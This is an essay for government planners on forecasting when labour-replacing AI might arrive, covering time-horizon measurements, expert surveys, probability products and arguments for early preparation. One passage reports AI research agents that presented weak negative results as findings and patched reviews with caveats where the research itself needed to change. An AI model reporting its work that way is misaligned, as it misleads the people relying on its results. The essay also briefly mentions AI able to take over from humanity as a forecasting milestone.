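Small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, the chance is 90 per cent. This also means that long tasks can become feasible quickly as error rates fall. The agent's chance of success drops to one half after about 69 steps at 99 per cent per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9 per cent, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors can do longer tasks still.

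METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long these tasks can be. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's **50 per cent time horizon**. The **80 per cent time horizon** is the task length at which the chance is 80 per cent, which equals h divided by 4^(1/β). If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model takes or how long it can run unattended.

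METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5 at 214 minutes. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It has grown faster since. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, so the improvement also holds at a higher success rate.

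A 50 per cent success rate is more useful when failures are easy to spot. Suppose each attempt at a programming task costs $100, and a test reveals at once whether the program works. The employer can keep trying until it does, which takes two attempts and costs $200 on average. But if the task is to run a payroll, and an accountant must redo the work to find any mistakes, the employer saves nothing. A payroll department might need 99.9 per cent reliability, and an 80 per cent horizon gives little idea of how far off that is. The objection is now much weaker for software that a computer can test, but it still applies to work in which mistakes are costly and hard to see.

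### Physical work

Robots have improved much more slowly than software. No collection of recorded movements is as large as the text on the internet, and a robot that learns by trial and error in a real building breaks things. Researchers therefore run very large numbers of trials in simulation, as described in AAAI's chapter. But a robot may learn to do well in a simulator that leaves out whatever makes the real task difficult.

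PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. This goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, but the task is narrow and the setting was designed for machines. If the 96 per cent refers to individual parts, a robot that sorts 1,000 parts in a shift gets 40 wrong, and someone has to find them. A robot carer that helps elderly people out of the bath would need to fail far less often, while working in a different bathroom every hour.

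AAAI's chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the components. Even so, the results of 2026 have weakened the objection about robotics less than the others. This objection also matters more for labour-replacing AI than for AGI, because most definitions of AGI don't require physical work.

### Inventing the next method

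If current methods did hit one of these limits, AI might help researchers get past it. Sarma and colleagues describe a more pessimistic view, in which current systems also cannot invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to make the breakthrough themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the route from human-level to superhuman AI, suggests a possible reason: a model that learns from human concepts may become unable to form new ones from raw data.

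Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can do original AI research. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's research question to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments and its own computer. It also had web access, but could not look up the answer because it was not online. Each paper's human authors, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

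They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But they abandoned these ideas after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the research. Both stopped with time left and more than half of the money unspent. They also exceeded the conference's length limit.

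Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software they first used had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared.

The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. It covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous review might not have been more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated the process. Companies have also released stronger models since the test. Still, the agents' mistakes were in judgement, such as failing to see that an approach was not working, and models with longer time horizons on well-defined software tasks may still make them.

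Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts, including one where the task was to speed up the training of small language models. Google's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms by generating many candidate programs and keeping the best. A search like this could perhaps find a new method of building AI without anything resembling good scientific judgement, if someone could find a way to score the candidates without much computing. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model, saving its researchers weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models does not mention this work.

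So the first serious test did not refute the claim that AI cannot invent its own successor, but it could not have established the claim either. Even if the claim is true, human researchers could still find a new method, and they now have agents that do the engineering for them.

### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, tried to quantify the combined obstacles. They wrote it for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require robots and large-scale deployment, so their target is very close to labour-replacing AI. Both think AGI is likely eventually, and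 Sanders worked at OpenAI, so neither is a sceptic about AI in general.

They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the ones before it had happened. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all ten happen:

| Step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
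| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

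The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying a long list of probabilities gives a small number almost regardless of what one believes about each step. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, and ten at 58 per cent give the 0.4 per cent in the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs is fair.

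One way it could go wrong is if the estimates are not properly conditional. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI turns out to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, and a 50 per cent chance that it turns out to be hard, in which case each has a 20 per cent chance. Considered alone, every step has a 55 per cent chance, and 0.55¹⁰ is about 0.25 per cent. The correct answer is:

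0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 17 per cent

The first answer is too low by a factor of about 70 because it leaves out what we would learn from each success. Once the first step has succeeded, AI is probably easy, so the chance of the second rises to 77 per cent and the chance of the third to 87 per cent. To get the product right, a forecaster has to judge each step while imagining that several surprising things have already happened, which is hard to do ten times in a row.

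Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they did this. For instance, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does, so they raised that estimate. They also thought that success would make regulation and war more likely, which lowers the product. Both adjustments are sensible, but readers cannot check whether they are large enough.

The product is also too low if one of the steps is unnecessary. For example, AI may not need to learn faster than humans. If a system started learning surgery in 2030 and took ten years at a human pace, it would be ready by 2040, and its owner could then copy it a million times, whereas each human surgeon has to be trained separately.

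Several of the estimates look different at the end of 2026. The 60 per cent estimate for algorithms seems low for work on a computer, given the results in mathematics and software, although agents' failures at research show that something is still missing. The second step, fast learning, remains unsettled for the reasons given above about learning on the job.

The 16 per cent estimate for cost lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI would probably need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power and 10,000 times as much, and they put the brain's at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They thought that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by at most a factor of 100. Sarma and colleagues caution that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude. There is now some direct evidence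 about prices. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a budget of $3,000 for six days of round-the-clock work, or about $21 an hour, and used less than half of it. So an agent that can do the engineering for an AI research project already costs less than $25 an hour, excluding the computers for its experiments. It does not meet the condition, because it could not do the rest of the researcher's job. But if better training can supply the missing ability without a huge increase in computing power, 16 per cent is much too low.

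The 60 per cent estimate for robots still looks reasonable. Spending on chips and data centres has grown quickly. Sarma and colleagues put it at more than $300 billion a year for companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and Tom's Hardware reports that those four planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Regulation may have become a greater obstacle, since thezvi reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is now asking for laws to slow the most advanced AI. The AI results of 2026 are no reason to change the estimates for pandemics or depressions.

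If a reader raises the first two steps to 90 per cent each, cost to 60, robots to 80 and chips to 70, and leaves the rest unchanged, the product becomes 10 per cent. That is about 25 times the original 0.4 per cent and at the bottom of the judges' range. Even if all five technical steps were certain, the other five would limit the product to 38 per cent. The list is much more reliable than the 0.4 per cent estimate, and is most useful for finding which step two people disagree about.

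### If current methods fail

Suppose the sceptics are right, and in 2030 companies give up on large neural networks as a route to labour-replacing AI. That would be a very good reason to expect labour-replacing AI later, but not to think it impossible, because the failure of one method is weak evidence about untried methods.

A planner can put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that current methods have a 40 per cent chance of producing labour-replacing AI by 2045, and that if they will not, there is a 3 per cent chance each year from 2027 onwards that someone builds an alternative that works. The total chance by 2045 is then about 66 per cent. If the planner learned today that current methods would fail, her estimate would fall to 44 per cent. She might well think 3 per cent a year too high. At 1 per cent a year, her estimate after learning this would be 17 per cent,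 which most governments would still regard as a serious risk.

People who doubt current methods need not think human-level AI is far off. LeCun, who rejects language models as the way to get there, said in October 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. His estimate was not far from those of people who are enthusiastic about language models.

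A new method would also be harder to predict than a better version of an old one. METR can extend its time-horizon curve by a few months with some confidence because the models on it are broadly similar. *From AGI to ASI* warns that forecasts reaching past a change of method are "quite vacuous", since nobody knows how much computing power, data or energy the new method would need. It might need less than current methods do, in which case companies could run it straight away in the data centres they are building now.

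Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2024 Ball opposed a California bill on AI safety, partly because the models of the time could not reflect on their work and catch their own mistakes. He promised to change his mind if models gained that ability. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the same year, and within weeks Ball concluded that it was the breakthrough he had described. Ball only had to revise an opinion, but a finance ministry that had cancelled its payment system when current methods stalled would have to start a six-year project from the beginning.

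## How far can a planner rely on forecast dates?

A finance ministry that plans by date will find published forecasts for something like human-level AI ranging from 2028 to 2116. These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters are answering different questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports what its authors call the largest survey of its kind. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in October 2023, for AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. They had asked nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can see how opinion has changed.

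Other forecasts are more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of experts and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions. The website Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the entries. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his whole probability distribution. Toby Ord reproduces it, along with his own, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

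| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans in every possible task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; conditional median 2050 |
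| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |

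None of these events exactly matches labour-replacing AI. The automation of every occupation comes closest, but it is a stricter test because a single occupation that machines could not do would delay it. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This sets a high standard for work such as accounting but excludes physical work such as plumbing. Metaculus questions must be resolvable by agreed criteria. Sarma and colleagues think this requirement narrows the target and probably makes the site's dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

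The institute's experts forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and people can disagree about that long after the fact. Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* arguing that the best current AI already counts as AGI. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had also presented an earlier forecast of panellists' opinions as a plain probability, and corrected its report after a critic noticed. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would pick the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to what had happened by 2030, not that rapid progress had a 23 per cent chance.

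A ministry would also have to add some years to most of these dates before using them to predict wages. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still be unfit to run Apple, because it would know little about the company's culture and few people there would trust it. He guesses that reaching senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for events that have not happened yet.

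### A gap of 69 years

In the 2023 survey by Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, the respondents' median date for "full automation of labour", the second event in the table, was 69 years later than their median date for "high-level machine intelligence", the first. This is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can outperform people at every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

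Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit the question, which was when every occupation would become *automatable*, not when employers would replace their staff. People can go on doing an automatable job for decades.

More likely, the two wordings bring different things to mind. Someone who reads "every task" may picture short pieces of work, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray, and notice how many of them AI can already do. Someone who reads "all occupations" may look for the one that will be automated last, and think of surgeons or nursery teachers. Nobody can confirm this from the medians alone, but other evidence suggests that answers depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same event in different ways can move the estimate by 10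 to 15 years.

The shape of the distribution makes the gap look larger. Respondents' probability for high-level machine intelligence rises from 10 to 50 per cent in 20 years, about two points a year. For full automation the same rise takes 79 years, about half a point a year. If every respondent raised their probabilities by five points, the median for high-level machine intelligence would move two or three years earlier, and the median for full automation about ten. This may be why the full-automation median fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116, while the median for high-level machine intelligence fell by 13, from 2060 to 2047.

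Comparing the probabilities for a single year is more useful. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation about 15 per cent, if its probability rises in a straight line between the two published points. The ministry's estimate of the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2047 could therefore more than triple depending on which question it read.

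Many respondents probably had no settled view about the date and worked one out from the wording of the question. Their answers are still some use to a planner, because the early part of the distribution changes less with the wording. The two wordings gave 10 per cent dates of 2027 and 2037, ten years apart, but medians of 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. On either wording, researchers in 2023 saw at least a one-in-ten chance that machines would be able to do all human work within 14 years. That is more useful than either median to a ministry deciding whether to insure against early arrival.

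### Forecasters without a track record

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate as 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A weather forecaster can check her calibration within a few months. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in this way, because AGI has not arrived under the definitions in the table, and when it does there will be only one result to check. If it arrived in 2029, a forecaster who had given it a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 would not necessarily have been wrong, and one who had given it a 90 per cent chance might have been lucky.

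The record of older predictions is not encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. The study could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction. But the dataset was small, and most historical predictions were informal, with vague targets.

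Forecasters do seem to respond to evidence. If they always put AGI 20 years ahead, their date would move one year later with every year that passed. Instead, the survey median moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and Metaculus's forecast went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, the survey's median of 2047 was still 24 years ahead, just inside Armstrong and Sotala's range.

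A long run of forecast revisions in one direction is a bad sign. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. Either progress surprised forecasters several times in a row, or they reacted too little each time. A planner can't assume that the date will keep moving closer. In late 2025, for example, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when METR's 80 per cent time horizon for AI models would reach eight hours. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected the horizon to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The institute has written elsewhere this year that recent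 benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Even a forecaster who did well on that question might do badly on AGI, because skill at short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which group to trust more. In one tournament on existential risk, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

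Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted dates as a signal with low robustness. They give high ratings to the general movement towards earlier dates and to the growth in computing power and investment. Forecasts of economic impact, which the finance ministry needs most, also get a low rating. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not whether they have proved accurate.

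### Ord's broad timelines

Ord thinks people should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long. He thinks everyone should have a broad timeline, with probability spread over a very wide range of years, because the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree enormously. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These people come from different fields and bring different evidence, and nobody is well placed to pick one view and dismiss the rest. Ord's second reason is that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave distributions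 in 2023 for AI that could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, their medians were far apart but their ranges overlapped a good deal. Since then Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, and the peak of his distribution is in 2028. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. Ord divides the distribution by US presidential term:

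| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later terms | 24% |

A planner who acted only on the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three. She would have no protection if AI came before 2029, and would miss whatever she could have done with the extra time if it came after 2033. (Ord describes these as chances of transformative AI, although Kokotajlo's forecast was for AI that matches top human experts. It is easy to slip between definitions, even in an essay that warns about doing so.)

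Ord's own distribution is wider. He gives transformative AI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving within three years, 20 per cent within five, and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than a century. He doubts that any single number can convey this. If Kokotajlo told a minister "four years", she would probably take that to mean "between three and five". If he explained the whole distribution, Ord thinks she would reply that he has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers this a better summary than "four years", though it understates how much information the distribution contains.

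Ord names two mistakes that are common in policy. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts consider that outcome credible too. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord expects it to last until the events arrive, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. A finance ministry could easily make both mistakes at once by planning for 2050 because that suits its budget and promising to look again when the experts agree.

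Ord instead recommends a portfolio. He argues that governments should hedge against early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. He thinks they do far too little of this. People who already work on the risks of AI may make the opposite mistake and neglect the chance that labour-replacing AI arrives late.

If labour-replacing AI comes late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, perhaps because a financial bubble burst, and unemployment may already be in double figures. US export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. Ord therefore advises planners to be more open to ideas that would not work today and to rely less on those that depend on who is in charge now.

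A late arrival would also leave time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI.

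The finance ministry can apply the same reasoning to its payment system, which takes six years to build. Interpolating between Ord's figures gives around a one-in-four chance that transformative AI arrives before the system is finished. This risk reduces the system's expected value by less than a quarter, because it would still be worth having if it opened a year after wages collapsed, and wages might not collapse as soon as the AI exists.

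No single person or office has to prepare for every date. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord suggests that people specialise, with some working on what would matter if AI came within two years and others on what would matter if it took fifteen. His example is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten. He sees nothing wrong with choosing a horizon, as long as people don't treat it as certain or all choose the same one.

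### Are the milestones too vague?

Ord describes his threshold through examples, such as AI being able to take over from humanity, having made half of all people permanently unemployable, or having doubled the rate of technological progress. A reader of the essay objected that these events are very different and that each is vague. People could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over, and it is hard to say what makes someone permanently unemployable rather than just out of work.

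Ord accepts that the milestones are vague and could be reached at different times. But he knows of no precise definition that would also mark the deadline by which preparations need to have worked. He could forecast when AI will be able to replace 99 per cent of remote jobs, which someone could check, but he would then need a second forecast of how that date relates to the things he cares about. The last 1 per cent of jobs might also cause him difficulty, because humans may keep some of them for reasons of legal responsibility.

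This is a fair defence for someone worried about an AI takeover, but it helps the finance ministry less, because only one of the three examples is about work. Even if the ministry accepts Ord's argument for a broad distribution, it still needs a different one for wages, and the median of that distribution could be earlier or later than 2038.

Another objection is that most people should concentrate on early arrival even if the distribution is broad. One of Ord's readers argued that work aimed at the next few years has more influence, because early arrival is more dangerous and less of the world will have changed by then. He added that such work would usually still be useful if AI came later. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats the question as open. It separates the probability of each timeline from the good that a given effort would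 do if that timeline came true, and a planner has to consider both.

### Does the date change what anyone should do?

If the right actions are the same for every plausible date, the unreliability of the dates hardly matters. Brundage (2022), who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, came close to this view in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*. He granted that a planner who expected AGI in one year should act differently from one who expected it in 100, but thought that within a more reasonable range the correct actions are "mostly insensitive to timeline variations".

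He argued partly from experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but being right did not help them prepare very much. Someone still had to study each new system, find its risks and coordinate with other organisations, and much of this was impossible to do in advance.

In *AGI timelines in governance*, Campos (2022) replied that plans for AGI in five to ten years should look very different from plans for AGI in 15 to 20 years or more. He used 2030 as the dividing line. The percentages below are his confidence that an approach is more promising, or a warning more important, if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives after, or the reverse.

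| Action | Brundage | Campos |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | Get serious regulation started now | Working with national governments is more promising if AGI comes after 2030 (65%) |
| Practice inside AI companies | Improve risk assessment and publication norms now | Promoting a security mindset (85%) and corporate governance (75%) are more promising if it comes before 2030 |
| Coordination | Improve dialogue among developers now | Be wary of large-scale efforts if it comes before 2030 (80%) |
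| Public awareness | Depends little on the date | Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public if it comes before 2030 (60%) |
| Recruitment | Get able, well-intentioned people into companies and governments now | Before 2030, target senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%); after 2030, build a broad community (90%) |
| Very expensive projects, such as funding a preferred AI company | May depend on the date | Not on his list |
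| A safety community in China | Not on his list | More promising if AGI comes after 2030 (80%) |

Brundage added the expensive projects in response to a commenter who pointed out that if AGI within ten years becomes twice as likely, it is worth spending twice as much on something that is only useful in that case.

The two lists conflict less than they seem to. Brundage lists what somebody should be working on, while Campos lists where to send a limited number of people. Campos also writes as an outsider deciding whom to lobby. He expects governments to be slow, so he would rather focus on companies if AGI is close. A finance ministry can't make that choice, because it is part of the government. If new laws take seven years, the ministry has reason to start sooner.

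Brundage said he would reconsider if someone showed him a realistic case in which dates within a reasonable range led to substantially different policies. The ministry's payment system seems to be such a case, since the ministry could wait if it had a reliable date of 2050 but not if the date were 2032. But the example depends on the dates being reliable. A ministry with a distribution as wide as Ord's would have to take arrival in the 2030s seriously whether its median was 2038 or 2045. One of Campos's readers similarly argued that moving a median by two years changes the chance of arrival by any given year by only a few percentage points. Brundage's claim is therefore more convincing for the revisions forecasters actually make than for a large change in the whole distribution.

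Campos replied that large funders should consider the full distribution, but that a single person or organisation would find this too demanding and should pick a year by which to have solved its part of the problem. This is close to Ord's advice about specialising. Campos's approach can go wrong when people use the median as their year. *Enough about AI timelines*, a later post that shares much of Brundage's original view, describes people giving up good projects because the best returns might not come until 2029. They then spend months looking for something faster, which usually turns out to be worse. They overlook the first project's benefits before the median date and the large chance that AI arrives after it.

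Brundage has since changed his mind. He now thinks most policymakers will not act unless they believe the matter is urgent, so where it is urgent, someone has to explain credibly why. He points to the many warnings about pandemics before Covid. A forecast date might not change which policies a ministry plans, but it could determine whether the minister considers them.

### Forecasts that change what happens

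When people act on a forecast, they can change whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and each company worked to keep up because it expected its competitors to. Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

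Forecasts of AGI could be self-fulfilling. A company that predicts powerful AI within three years finds it easier to raise money and hire researchers, which may bring the date closer. Outsiders treat its spending as evidence that the prediction was sound. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning is circular, because some of the firms that invest most also make the boldest predictions. Companies may also be spending because they fear falling behind a rival, whatever they believe about the date. Little money changes hands in betting markets on distant events, so a rich participant with a stake in AI could move the price to support a story about how soon it will arrive.

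A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a warning of mass unemployment by 2032 persuaded a legislature to restrict the use of AI at work, the unemployment might not happen, and people would remember the forecaster as an alarmist. Sometimes a forecaster loses credibility without having been wrong. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because much of the press reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration of what might happen.

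The finance ministry would have the same problem with any date it published. If it announced that it was planning for wages to collapse in 2035, some students might decide against training as accountants. By 2032 firms could be short of junior accountants, and might buy the machines earlier than they otherwise would have.

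## Is it enough reason to prepare that such AI may be possible?

If the finance ministry cannot rely on a forecast date, it can try to decide without one. The argument for planning by possibility runs as follows:

1. If labour-replacing AI arrived and the government was unprepared, the harm would be very large.
2. The preparations that would prevent most of this harm take years.
3. Nobody will know the date of arrival early enough to start preparing then.
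4. Labour-replacing AI is a credible possibility within the period the government plans for.
5. So the government should start preparing now.

The income from such machines would go to their owners, and the ministry would need a law and a working system to move some of it to everyone else. This is a reply to anyone who disputes the first premise because a country full of such machines would be very rich and could easily afford to help people.

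In support of the second premise, Sarma and colleagues write that it takes years of legislation and administration to provide extra money for unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses and benefits that follow workers between jobs. Governments can sometimes move faster. In 2020 the US government began sending payments to households within weeks of passing a law to do so. But it already had most households' details in its tax records, and it could borrow against future taxes, many of them on wages.

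The third premise requires only that the warning be shorter than the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build a policy and having it work. Toby Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, which would be far too late to start building a system that takes six years. But the ministry might well get a month's warning, which is enough for a measure that takes a month. The argument therefore supports an early start only on slow preparations.

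*Radical Optionality*, a proposal published by LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), makes a similar argument about a government's ability to oversee AI. It starts from a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and adds that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or what risks they will bring. It concludes that governments should build capacity that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios. Like other planning based on possibility, this argument needs a time horizon but not a predicted date.

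Neither version mentions what the preparations cost. Most of the objections below concern that omission, or the word "credible" in the fourth premise.

### Russell's asteroid

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers colleagues who thought superhuman AI too distant to worry about. He fears machines that people cannot control and does not discuss wages, but his reasoning applies to both. He argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will occur. If astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts another version, in which humanity sends an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation that has emailed to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

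Russell is right that a distant date is not in itself a reason to wait. But in both of his examples, the asteroid and the email from aliens, people know that something is coming, whereas some people doubt that labour-replacing AI will ever exist.

Suppose instead that the asteroid had a one in fifty chance of hitting Earth. Governments would probably start with the cheapest measures, paying at once for more telescope time and perhaps for the design of a spacecraft to deflect it. They might put off building the spacecraft until an impact looked more likely. Further observation would eventually show them whether the asteroid was going to hit, an advantage the finance ministry lacks.

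Russell criticises a report by the AI100 organisation for claiming, without argument, that superhuman robots are probably not possible. He asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. His question supports only the claim that such AI is possible in principle. His answer to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars, is more useful. Russell replies that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but people are already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. Their effort makes it more credible that such AI will arrive, although other expensive projects have failed.

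The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks Russell has not made nearly a sufficient case for "such a huge ask", because we are far from knowing the rough outlines of such distant systems. An engineer can plan to deflect an asteroid because she knows it will be a rock moving at a certain speed. The finance ministry knows less than the engineer, but still something. It can know that people without wages will need money without knowing how the machines work, but it cannot design a tax on the machines' profits without some idea of who will own them and where.

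### Planning as defence ministries do

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should plan for AGI, including its early arrival, as defence planners do for events that may never happen. Defence planners disagree about the likelihood of a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, but they draw up responses without waiting to agree. They look for events that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will come.

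Language models drafted most of the RAND report under human review, so readers should judge the proposal on its merits and not on RAND's reputation.

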